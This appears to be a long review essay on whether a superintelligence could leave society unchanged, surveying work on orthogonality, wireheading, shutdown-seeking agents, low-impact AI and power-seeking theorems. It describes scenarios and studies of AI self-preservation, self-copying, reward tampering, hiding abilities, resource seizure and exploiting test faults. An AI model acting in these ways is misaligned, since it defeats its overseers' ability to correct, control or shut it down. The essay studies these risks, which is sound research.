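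The opposite mistake is to treat more activity as more value. Smith reports that scientists who use AI are publishing far more papers, but that many of them seem to be of low quality and could overwhelm reviewers. Similarly, if programmers wrote twice as much code while testing and customer demand stayed the same, their companies might release hardly any more products. A firm could also become more efficient without earning more profit, if competitors with the same tools forced it to lower its prices. Its customers would still benefit, so low profits alone would not show that AI had failed.

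### "The Gentle Singularity"

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff had started and that digital superintelligence was close, although life was less strange than one might expect. He predicted that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. The mathematical results suggest that his first prediction was about right.

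Altman expects superintelligence to have large effects. He imagines people building the first million humanoid robots, which then mine materials, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He thinks it is hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. But he expects each advance to become routine soon after it arrives, so that the Singularity happens "bit by bit" and people find it manageable. He writes that people will still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s.

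Growth can be enormous without feeling sudden. If output grew by 10 per cent a year, it would be 17 times larger after 30 years, compared with 1.8 times at the usual 2 per cent. People would see the same proportional change each year and might get used to it, but only if the growth rate stayed roughly constant. Under hyperbolic growth, a change that took a decade at first would eventually take a few weeks. Altman expects progress to keep accelerating, but his passages about adapting to it fit steady exponential growth better.

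In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi replies that Altman sets a very low bar for continuity. People loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE too, so those activities would survive almost any change that left people alive. He also argues that being close to building a superintelligence shouldn't make the world look strange, because the strangeness comes from having one.

That second objection is a sound reply to Altman. If superintelligence does not exist yet, we would expect a calm world under both the gentle and the violent forecasts, so the calm is not evidence for either. It would be evidence only if Smith and Sosin were right that superintelligence has already arrived.

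The two men also disagree about whether people can adapt. Altman compares the coming change to the industrial revolution, after which people found new jobs and new things to want. Zvi answers that machines would do the new jobs too, except where customers insist on a human. He gives the example of chess, where teams of people and computers could beat computers playing alone for a time, until the people no longer added anything. Chess is a closed game with fixed rules, so the same need not happen in every occupation, but it shows that useful cooperation between people and machines may be temporary.

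Altman also reported that some scientists already considered themselves two or three times more productive. The economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages had not risen as much. Zvi asked an AI model, which replied that contracts hold wages down, employers keep part of the gain and pay takes years to adjust. These reasons are valid, but they do not confirm the scientists' estimates. A better test would be whether a given research budget produces more useful discoveries, such as approved drugs, though this would take years to find out.

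Zvi returned to the subject in August 2026 with *The Three AI Pills*, which dismisses the claim that life will change little after the Singularity as an attempt to reassure the public. Altman has a commercial reason to be reassuring, though that doesn't make him wrong. Zvi also mentions a milder view, that the future will differ from the present about as much as 2026 differs from 1926. Even this would be a large change, since at 2 per cent a year, income per person grows about sevenfold in a century.

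### Three explanations

The three main explanations for why such capable systems have changed the world so little are that they aren't superintelligent, that their effects will come later, and that intelligence matters less than people thought.

OpenAI's agents depend on human direction, which supports the view that today's systems fall short of superintelligence. A system that is brilliant at half of a job but unreliable at the rest still needs a supervisor. This could keep its economic effect small until it becomes reliable. It might then no longer need the supervisor, and the effect could grow quickly.

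Others expect AI's effects to be delayed even if the systems stop improving. Zvi thinks most people have no idea what the best AI can do, because they have used only ChatGPT, for trivial purposes, and remember its old mistakes. He believes existing AI would eventually matter as much as the internet. Teslo, who sees clinical trials as medicine's main bottleneck, blames governance and other frictions for AI's slow economic effect. The weak-link model also predicts a delay.

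Sosin holds that intelligence matters less than people thought and, like Kelly, argues that reasoning cannot replace experiments. Vinding argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. He notes that most engines and energy technologies already run at 15 to 40 per cent of their maximum possible efficiency. A machine at 40 per cent could improve by a factor of 2.5 at most, and one at 15 per cent by a factor of less than 7. More intelligent engineers could build more machines, but this would take materials, energy and time.

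However, Sosin expects AI to eventually have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, though not overnight (*The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*). His "incremental" superintelligence would therefore fail the test of social inertness over a long enough period.

Zvi doubts that people are anywhere near the limit of what intelligence can do. In a debate he quotes, the AI researcher Adrien Ecoffet asked whether an extremely persuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles in under ten years for less than $50 billion, with existing construction technology. The policy writer Dean Ball said no, because he didn't think AI would realistically reform the state's environmental law and steer the money through its government. Zvi said yes, but thought the AI would in effect take over the state government along the way. They disagree about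 whether intelligence can overcome political obstacles, and nobody has tested an AI anywhere near as persuasive as the one Ecoffet described.

All three explanations predict small effects at first, so today's national statistics cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ on what happens when an organisation keeps the same AI for several years and when it replaces that AI with a more capable one.

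| Explanation | Organisations keep the same AI for years | Organisations switch to a much more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI is not superintelligent | Gains soon level off | Gains rise sharply as the need for human help falls |
| The effects are delayed | Gains keep growing as people reorganise their work | Little extra gain at first |
| Intelligence matters less than people thought | Gains soon level off | Little extra gain, even after several years |

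A large company could test this by randomly assigning an older model to some branches and a newer one to others, and following both groups for at least three years. Suppose output per worker rose by 2 per cent in every branch in the first year. If the increase reached 8 per cent in both groups by the third year, the delay would be mainly due to reorganisation. If only the branches with the newer model reached 8 per cent, the older model's limitations would be the main obstacle. If both groups stayed at 2 per cent, greater intelligence would have added little to that kind of work.

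The experiment would have to cover several kinds of work, because results for programmers might not hold for nurses. It could also miss gains that require whole industries to change together, such as those from a new way of testing drugs. Current models may also be too weak for the comparison to reveal much about superintelligence. A jump in gains with a better model would show that ability still mattered, but if there were no jump, it might only mean that the two models were too similar.

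## Could a superintelligence have no motive to act?

People act because they want things such as food, affection or status, and most of those wants come from evolution. A machine need not have any of them. It might be able to transform medicine or win a war and do neither, because it has no motive to. But it would still affect society if people used it for their own purposes.

### Intelligence without human motives

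*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard argument for separating intelligence from motives. Its orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end, which is useful whatever the end is. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi.

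Writers usually cite the orthogonality thesis as a warning. Bostrom himself concludes that we can't assume a superintelligence would have the benevolence or humility that people associate with wisdom. By the same reasoning, it could lack ambition, since greed and love of power are human traits too. Its final goal might be to leave the world as it is, or to be switched off. But we shouldn't expect it to be content with little either, because Bostrom also lists indifference to material things among the traits we can't assume.

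The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, and Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also argues that agents with very different final goals would seek survival and resources as means to those goals. A machine that only wanted to calculate digits of pi might want to use every computer on Earth, without caring about people.

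This argument about survival applies only to a system that already has a goal. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's story about a chatbot facing shutdown, from which he concluded, "They want to survive like we do." The researchers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, then gave it an email saying that the company had abandoned that aim and was shutting the chatbot down, and explaining how it might copy itself to another server. Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. He may be right, but a subgoal has to serve some other goal, and here the researchers had supplied one. The test therefore shows little about what a system would do if nobody had given it a goal.

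### Goals found by reason

The opposing view is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself what is worth doing. Perhaps there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is motivated to act on them. A superintelligence would understand them better than people do, so it would not keep pursuing a pointless goal such as counting sand.

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, learning moral facts would not change a machine's goals. Hume's view supports Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except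 pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

This reply works partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. A critic could object that a mind far better than people in virtually all domains would also be better at ethics. Even so, it could be good at ethical reasoning without being moved by it, just as a historian of religion can explain why believers fast without fasting herself.

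Other writers expect goals to develop as a system operates. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, assume that a superintelligence would have to be able to form its own goals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in a 2015 review of Bostrom's book, contrasts Bostrom's picture of a machine that maximises a fixed reward with the "open-ended intelligence" described by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. Such a mind organises itself and keeps outgrowing what it was while interacting closely with a changing environment. Goertzel thinks the dangers look much smaller on this view.

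None of this leads naturally to inaction. If moral facts motivated a superintelligence, most moral theories would tell it to prevent deaths when it could do so easily, and it might be able to prevent millions. It would stay out of human affairs only if it concluded that interfering was wrong even to save lives. If it concluded that nothing matters, it would have no reason to adopt a new goal or to give up the one it had, so a machine calculating pi could carry on. An open-ended intelligence would have to keep interacting with its surroundings, because it develops through that interaction. Inaction is more likely to result from how people design a system than from anything the system discovers.

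### Systems that only answer questions

A system might have no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish intelligence from agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have intelligence without agency. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its developers would train it to explain data rather than to achieve outcomes.

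Even a system that only makes predictions can have a reason to influence events. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. If a trusted AI announces a 99 per cent chance, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Either forecast would be correct if published. But under the squared-error score used earlier for the biased coin, the 5 per cent forecast would average 0.0475, while the 99 per cent forecast would average 0.0099, and lower is better. Training that rewarded accuracy about real events could therefore favour a system that caused bank failures.

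Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. In that world, only the answer of 5 per cent is correct. They would also use a second copy of the system as a guardrail to block any prediction that would influence the world unacceptably if published, for instance by swaying an election.

Proponents of Scientist AI argue that more computing power would make the system safer, because its training task has a single best solution and more computing would bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current AI becomes more prone to deception as developers train it with more computing. Without this kind of stability, an apathetic superintelligence might acquire motives as it became more capable. But Scientist AI is a research plan, and its proponents argue for it without equations, so it is uncertain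 whether the system would stay free of goals if its abilities became superhuman.

Even if a superintelligence had no motive to act, people would act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use their Scientist AI to speed up research dramatically, including research on health. It could help to choose experiments by predicting what each one would reveal. They also want it to check the actions of other AI systems and to help people build superintelligent ones safely. If any of these uses succeeded, the Scientist AI would change society even without a motive to act.

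A user could also turn the system's answers into actions with a short computer program. The program would list 1,000 ways to win an election, ask the system how likely each is to succeed, carry out the most promising one and repeat the process the next day with new information. The system would still have no goal, but the system and program together would pursue one. A guardrail could block the answers, unless the user had a copy of the system without it. Kaindl and Ferdigg warn that a superintelligence with no motives of its own could cause substantial damage by following its creator's instructions.

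A superintelligence that only answered questions would still affect the world unless people asked it nothing important or ignored its answers. The owners of such an expensive machine would have little reason to do either.

### Machines that reward themselves

In the 1950s, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate part of their own brains. AI researchers use the word "wireheading" for a similar shortcut, in which a machine alters its reward signal instead of doing the work the signal was meant to measure. A sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning might try to reward itself this way. If it then lost interest in everything else, it would be apathetic, much as a drug addict can be.

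Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studied this possibility with a thought experiment. Everything an agent observes first passes through a "delusion box". The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box to deceive themselves. They then made the agents vulnerable by letting the environment alter their code.

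| Agent | What it tries to get | Does it use the box? | If the environment can alter its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum | It acts like an agent whose only aim is to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Yes, to fake those observations | It may find a safe place before using the box, or pursue the real goal |
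| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Yes, to show itself something easy to predict | It also tries to survive, but watching for danger brings prediction errors |
| Knowledge-seeking | Knowledge of its environment | Not consistently, because fake observations teach it little | It still explores, but more cautiously |

The reinforcement-learning agent does not have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives a probability P to the box existing, and would earn an average reward of r by working honestly, where 1 is the maximum. Trying the box earns at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box is there and at worst 0 if it isn't. Working honestly earns at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes that it would get the full reward in a world without a box. Trying the box is therefore better once

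P > 1/(2 − r)

The worse an agent does at its real task, the sooner it abandons it. An agent that earns 0.8 by honest work will switch by the time it is 83 per cent sure of the box, while one that earns 0.2 will switch by the time it is 56 per cent sure.

An agent that can't come to harm can use the box forever and ignore everyone else. But if someone can change its code, they can also end its supply of reward, so Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent has a reason to protect itself. It is well placed to do so because it only has to fake the reward and can still see the rest of its surroundings and reason about them. The goal-seeking agent has to fake its other observations too, so it might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

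Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" because they could not prove them all. Their argument that the reinforcement-learning agent acts like a survival agent covers only a simplified case, where the agent already knows how its environment works and its code can take only two forms. The results therefore indicate what such an agent would have reason to do, but not how a real machine with limited computing power would behave.

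Cohen, Hutter and Osborne support the first step of the argument in a later paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They argue that an agent can never be sure what its reward is for. Suppose people send a robot a reward whenever it has cleaned a room. The robot might conclude that its task is to clean rooms or to make the reward signal arrive. Both explanations fit everything it has seen, and no observation can refute the second. An agent that takes the second explanation seriously has a reason to take control of the signal.

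An agent that controlled its own reward would have a reason to keep that control. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for the conclusion that the best way to maximise reward, where feasible, is to tamper with it and stay in existence. They add that the agent would seek power and resources to keep the rewards coming. In an article on The Decoder, the researchers behind the 2022 paper wrote that releasing a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

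The further ahead such a machine looks, the more security it would want. Suppose it gives itself the maximum reward every second, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone notices and stops it. It can expect about ten years of reward. If it could cut the annual risk to 0.1 per cent by taking over the power supply and locking people out, it could expect about 1,000 years. A machine that cared only about the next minute would gain almost nothing from this, because the chance of someone stopping it within a minute is already only about one in five million.

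A self-rewarding machine might therefore be inert if it were very short-sighted. Cohen and colleagues consider this "myopia" as one of several remedies, though they have concerns about it. But taking control of a reward signal may require a plan that takes days. A machine that looks only a minute ahead would not make such a plan, and might just carry on with its job.

Developers could also try to prevent wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* suggests defining what an agent wants in terms of its model of the world rather than its observations. A robot that wants the room itself to be clean gains nothing by showing itself a false picture of a clean room. The method needs an accurate model, but the paper replies that an agent with a bad one would have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. If the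 method worked, it would remove this cause of apathy and leave a machine that wanted to change the real world.

Bengio and colleagues report that one leading developer has already seen a model try, and fail, to tamper with its reward. Real systems can therefore attempt this, but because the attempt failed, it provides no evidence about whether success would make a machine passive.

### Machines that want to be switched off

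A machine that wanted only to stop existing would seem to be the most reliable kind of apathetic superintelligence. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building systems with this single final goal. To get useful work from such a system, its developers would block its access to its off switch until it had done what they asked. They might lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the system learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off instead of using the skill against people.

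One way to train such a system is to reward it heavily whenever it presses a shutdown button. Another, from earlier research that Goldstein and Robinson cite, is to make all its rewards negative. If the system loses one point for every minute it is active and none while it is off, running for an hour scores −60 and stopping at once scores zero.

The goal of shutting down has an advantage over other modest goals. An agent that wants to make 1,000 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. Even if it is 99.999 per cent sure, it may use more and more resources to keep checking or to make extra paperclips in case it miscounted. An agent that wants to shut down can't do this after it succeeds, because it no longer exists. It is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has succeeded, since, as Descartes pointed out, anything that is thinking can be sure that it exists.

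Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable system might get past every obstacle and shut itself down immediately. They see this as a safe failure, which would show developers that their obstacles were too weak. It would also be the clearest case of an inert superintelligence, because the system would do nothing else before shutting down. Its builders would probably try again with a different design.

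If the machine couldn't reach the switch, it might try to make people press it. Suppose there were a 20 per cent chance that its owners would switch it off if it insulted them, and a 99 per cent chance if it caused a blackout. With no other goal to restrain it, it would cause the blackout unless it had an easier way to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson describe a milder case, in which a system asked for cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones instead. They suggest responding to bad behaviour with a "slow shutdown", which would reduce the system's computing power until it could barely function, without turning it off. The system would then be shut down sooner if it cooperated. This might work for a system that people can still control, but Goldstein and Robinson leave open whether anyone could design effective obstacles for a superintelligence.

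Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the difficulty is more general. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so sets back their other goals. An agent that prefers being on has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and one that prefers being off has a reason to get it pressed. An agent would leave the button alone only if it were indifferent between being on and being off, and a small change in what it expected from either could end that indifference.

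The exact meaning of "shutdown" matters too. A system that expected to be switched on again might set up defences for the time it was off. If training had accidentally taught it to value the number of shutdowns, it might want to restart and shut down as many times as possible. Goldstein and Robinson's most alarming example is a system that regards every copy of itself as part of itself. It might try to destroy the world to make sure no copy survived.

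A system might also try to disempower people before pressing its shutdown switch, in case a failed attempt left it no further chance. Goldstein and Robinson reply that a fight with humanity could go wrong, so simply trying to shut down would usually be more reliable. This is convincing when the system can reach the switch, but less so when people are guarding it and the system is powerful enough to expect to win.

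### Machines built to change little

Developers could instead give a system an ordinary task and penalise it for changing anything else. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, express this idea as

U = u − μR

The system chooses the action with the highest value of U. The first term, u, measures how well it does its task. R measures how much the world differs from one where nobody ever switched the system on, and μ (mu) sets how heavily that difference counts. Because u has a maximum value and R doesn't, the system can't justify an enormous impact by doing its task ever more thoroughly.

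This is close to making social inertness part of the machine's goal, since both compare the world with what it would have been without the system. To make that comparison meaningful, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the signal to turn on the system passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system can then compare its forecast of the future if the signal gets through with its forecast if the gas blocks it.

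The two futures would differ in the position of almost every atom, so R has to ignore trivial differences. One proposal describes the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. For each combination of values, the system works out how much its activation changes the probability of that combination, and R is the largest of these changes. The proposal assumes that a machine could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of the measurements.

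R measures only the differences that the system can predict. Suppose the system serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, this unpredictably changes his vote, and his vote decides the election. The breakfast had a large effect, but the system could not have foreseen it, so the effect adds almost nothing to R.

The choice of μ determines whether the system does anything useful. Suppose a system has found a cure for a disease, and u is the share of patients cured. The system can do nothing, give the cure to doctors in one country, or publish it worldwide. The values below are invented.

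| Action | u | R | U when μ = 2 | U when μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the cure to one country | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.06 |
| Publish the cure worldwide | 0.9 | 1 | −1.1 | 0.7 |

When μ is 2, the system does nothing, so it is harmless but useless. When μ is 0.2, it publishes the cure worldwide and changes millions of lives. No value of μ makes it choose the middle option. If its developers gradually lowered μ from 2, it would do nothing until μ fell below 0.9, then go straight to the action with the greatest impact. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly warn that developers might lower μ a million times without seeing any activity, and that the next step might take the system past safe actions to a dangerous one.

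The jump happens in this example because even the modest action has a fairly large impact. Doctors in one country could not keep a cure secret, and the news would affect research, investment and attitudes to AI everywhere. If R for the modest action were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the system would choose it whenever μ was between about 0.84 and 2. So a safe range can exist, but the developers are unlikely to have the numbers they need to find it. Armstrong and Levinstein think some tasks may have no safe range, because people would notice that the AI had done something and the consequences would spread.

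A useful cure has a large impact because its purpose is to make the world different. If a disease kills 500,000 people a year, a complete cure would leave up to five million more people alive after ten years. They would work, vote and have children, and hospitals would need fewer beds. R includes all these differences, good or bad. Armstrong and Levinstein designed it that way because they think nobody can list every harmful effect in advance. A system with a high enough μ would therefore withhold the cure, just as it would avoid starting a war, because the impact would be too large.

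They suggest several ways to let a system do some good without removing the penalty altogether. In one, the system helps to bring about something that could have happened by luck. Suppose people want to know which of 1,000 shares will rise the most. A random choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so there is an ordinary possible world in which they choose well without help. The developers instruct the system to keep the real world similar to that one. It can then recommend the best share, but is still penalised for any other change it makes.

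Another suggestion uses two systems, called Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each system's goal depends only on what would happen if the other were switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so supplying one correct coordinate would have little impact. Because both systems are on, the laser hits the asteroid and saves the world. The method fails if Alice and Bob can observe each other, because each would then have evidence against its assumption that the other is off.

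These methods make low-impact systems useful by allowing the large effects that people want, so a system that used them successfully would no longer be inert. They also depend on a good definition of impact. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel reviewed the proposals and found that a formal definition remained elusive.

A superintelligence may also have to act to keep R low. If people know that it exists, they may change their plans, and the world will then differ from one in which nobody switched it on. The system would have a reason to reverse those changes, perhaps by hiding its abilities or pretending to be broken. Armstrong and Levinstein propose keeping it in a sealed box so that people could not tell whether it was active, which would remove much of the reason for deception, although its developers would still know that they had built it.

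Even if one low-impact system worked perfectly, a large number of them could transform society. For example, a million systems that each made one small business slightly more efficient could together change the whole economy, even though no single system would noticeably change the world.

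## Would a superintelligence that is indifferent to people leave them alone?

A system whose goals don't involve people is more dangerous than a system with no goals, which does nothing unless somebody uses it. The system with goals acts on its own, and people may own something it can use. Someone with no interest in frogs might stay at home and do them no harm, or might destroy their marsh by draining it to build houses. A machine calculating digits of pi would be like the builder, because people have most of the computers it could use.

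### Minds that lose interest

Several superintelligences in fiction withdraw from people. In Stanisław Lem's "Golem XIV", the American military builds a supercomputer to plan its wars, but the machine prefers philosophy. It lectures people about their limits and eventually falls silent. Another machine in the book, Honest Annie, never talks to people at all. In Spike Jonze's film "Her" (2013), AI companions outgrow the users who love them and leave together, which breaks the users' hearts but leaves society intact.

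The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar prediction in a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea of the Singularity. He wrote that if a fraction of humanity "proceeds beyond view, it won't affect the bulk of humanity", who would barely notice. But he also thought that those who left would have to protect themselves from everyone else's envy and anger, and would still depend on other people for physical power. If so, they could hardly avoid affecting the people they left behind.

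Benford expected friction, such as breakdowns and power failures, to interrupt any departure. In *Singularity*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) objected that a superintelligence might get around the friction, and that the rest of humanity might follow once an interruption was over. He did think Benford had drawn a useful distinction between change for an individual, which may come quickly, and change for larger groups, which may come slowly. Forecasts about the two therefore need separate arguments.

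Atkins (2012), in *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You*, complains that people expect AI to be friendly or hostile because they assume they will matter to it. He suggests that an AI's interest in people might shrink as the gap in intelligence grows. It might then wall itself off or leave Earth, much as someone who woke up beside an anthill would probably move away rather than fight the ants or help them build a better mound.

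But people also destroy anthills when they build roads, whatever they think of ants. They leave most anthills alone because they have no better use for the ground, or because clearing it would take more effort than it's worth. So unless a superintelligence would have no use for what people have, the comparison with ants doesn't suggest that it would leave people alone.

In the discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney pointed out that lice and cockroaches thrive near people without understanding them, because their instincts fit the few human behaviours that matter to them. He thought people might likewise be able to predict some simple things about a superintelligence without understanding its thoughts.

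### Different goals, similar means

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that most highly capable systems would have reasons to protect themselves, keep their current goals and acquire resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make fewer if someone destroys it or reprograms it to make staples, and more if it gets extra metal. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in his 2012 paper on the motives of superintelligences.

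Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, a page from a reference site on AI safety and other subjects, defines the term more exactly. A kind of strategy, such as acquiring resources, is convergent if it includes the best strategies for most simply describable goals. The page's examples of goals are as different as making diamonds and keeping a single button pressed. Even a machine that cared only about keeping the button pressed could benefit from backup power and defences against anyone who might release the button.

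We might be unable to foresee how a superintelligence would get resources but still expect it to get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, replying to critics who object that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They give the example of a chess amateur, who can't predict the moves of a far stronger program but can be very confident that it will win.

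Others have expected powerful machines to get resources peacefully. The physicist Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that such machines would leave people alone. Other writers argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent machines would behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, both connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a mathematical model to test these claims.

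### A model of indifference

The model divides the universe into regions, one of which could be where people live. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions require resources, such as energy or tools, and some produce them. When the agent stops, it gives each region a score and adds the scores together. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever the region's state.

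An indifferent agent might seem to have no reason to touch the region. But the region may contain resources that would help the agent elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that returns every resource it borrows and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because it takes energy at first but later yields more. They prove three results about a region that offers a cheap lunch compatible with the agent's other plans:

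- If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best overall plans takes resources there.
- If those resources would also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, all of its best plans take resources there.
- This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than anything it could lose in the region.

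The proof of the second result is by contradiction. Suppose the agent's best plan left the region alone. Adding the cheap lunch to that plan wouldn't lower the agent's score for the region, because the agent doesn't care what happens there. It wouldn't lower the score for anywhere else either, because the lunch returns what it borrows. The extra resources would then raise the total score, so the original plan can't have been the best.

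A small version of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe illustrates this. It has two regions of six cells each. The agent's region begins as 000000, and the people's region begins as 010110, a pattern they like. The agent can burn any 0 or 1, which releases one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. At the end, it gets one point for every 1 in its own region and w points for every 1 in the people's region.

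If the agent couldn't use the people's region, it would burn three of its own cells to change the other three, and score 3 points. The table shows what it does when it can use both regions.

| w | The agent's best plan | People's region at the end | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burn all six of the people's cells and change all six of its own to 1 | XXXXXX | 6 |
| 0.25 | The same | XXXXXX | 6 |
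| 2 | Burn four of its own cells, then change the people's three 0s and one of its own to 1 | 111111 | 13 |

The people never keep their pattern. When w is 0.25, the agent cares a little about the people's region, but each 1 it burns there earns a full point elsewhere. When w is 2, it cares more about the people's region than about its own, but only about the number of 1s there, so it still ruins the pattern the people wanted.

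The region is safe from an indifferent agent only if taking the resources uses up more than they yield. If people defended their cells so that burning each one used up half a unit of the agent's energy, the agent would still burn some, because this would raise its score from 3 to 4. If burning a cell used up more than one unit, the agent would leave the region alone. Similarly, it would trade with people as long as it gained more from trade than from taking what they had.

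Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that stripping Earth would take too many resources to be worthwhile. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living things on it contain about ten times that much energy. Even if asteroids offered far more, a superintelligence could use Earth as well. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the work for general readers, adds that it might manipulate, exploit or compete with people, because it would have no reason to respect what they wanted.

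But the proofs show only that the agent takes some resources from a region, which it could do by putting one solar panel in an empty desert. The Bit Universe leads to a more drastic result because every cell contains usable energy and burning it requires no resources. The model also assumes an agent that can always find its best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say would make it "more or less omniscient". They accept that the model can't be used to predict when a more limited system would start stripping regions of their resources.

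### How many goals lead to power?

The agent in the Bit Universe has a goal that extra energy can help it achieve. In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked how common such goals are. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it best for an agent to keep more options open.

Suppose a machine can shut down, or stay on and then choose one of three final states. If we assign rewards to all four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore better under three-quarters of the reward schemes. If the machine could choose among 99 final states, staying on would be better under 99 per cent of the reward schemes.

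This result applies to rewards chosen at random and machines that pursue them perfectly. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and training may not produce such a machine. "Power" in the theorem also means the ability to reach many outcomes, and a machine can keep that ability, for example by staying on, without taking anything from people.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more cautious conclusion in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He also considered agents with randomly chosen desires, and found that they would be somewhat more likely to make choices that leave less to chance and choices that give them more options later. But he argued that these tendencies do not make catastrophe the default outcome.

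The size of the effect can vary so much because choices differ in how many outcomes they leave open. Shutting down leaves only one, so almost any alternative leaves more. But if a machine had to choose between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, and each choice led to a thousand possible outcomes, counting outcomes would give no reason to expect a seizure. We would need to know the machine's goals and whether the power station would help achieve them.

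Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He warns that this claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For example, controlling a bank gives more power than controlling a chip factory for some purposes and less for others. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, criticises a range of attempts to prove that AI is likely to seek power, including the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

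Whether an indifferent superintelligence would leave people alone depends mostly on whether its goals would always benefit from more resources. Keeping one museum at 20 degrees might take a few kilowatts and some spare equipment, but calculating digits of pi could use any amount of energy.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect a superintelligence to have unlimited goals. He suggests that training might give a machine a jumble of a hundred goals, at least one of which could always use a little more energy. If each goal independently had a 5 per cent chance of being unlimited, the chance that at least one was would be 99.4 per cent. But by the same reasoning, the more goals a machine has, the more likely it is that one of them involves protecting people.

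He also argues that an easygoing superintelligence would not last. A lazy machine might build a hardworking one to serve it, because that could take the least effort. And companies want AI that persists with hard problems. In one security test, OpenAI's o1-preview model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found another fault in the test and used it to restart the program and make it reveal the secret text the model was looking for. This shows that AI can be persistent and inventive at an assigned task, but not that it would seek resources beyond what the task needs.

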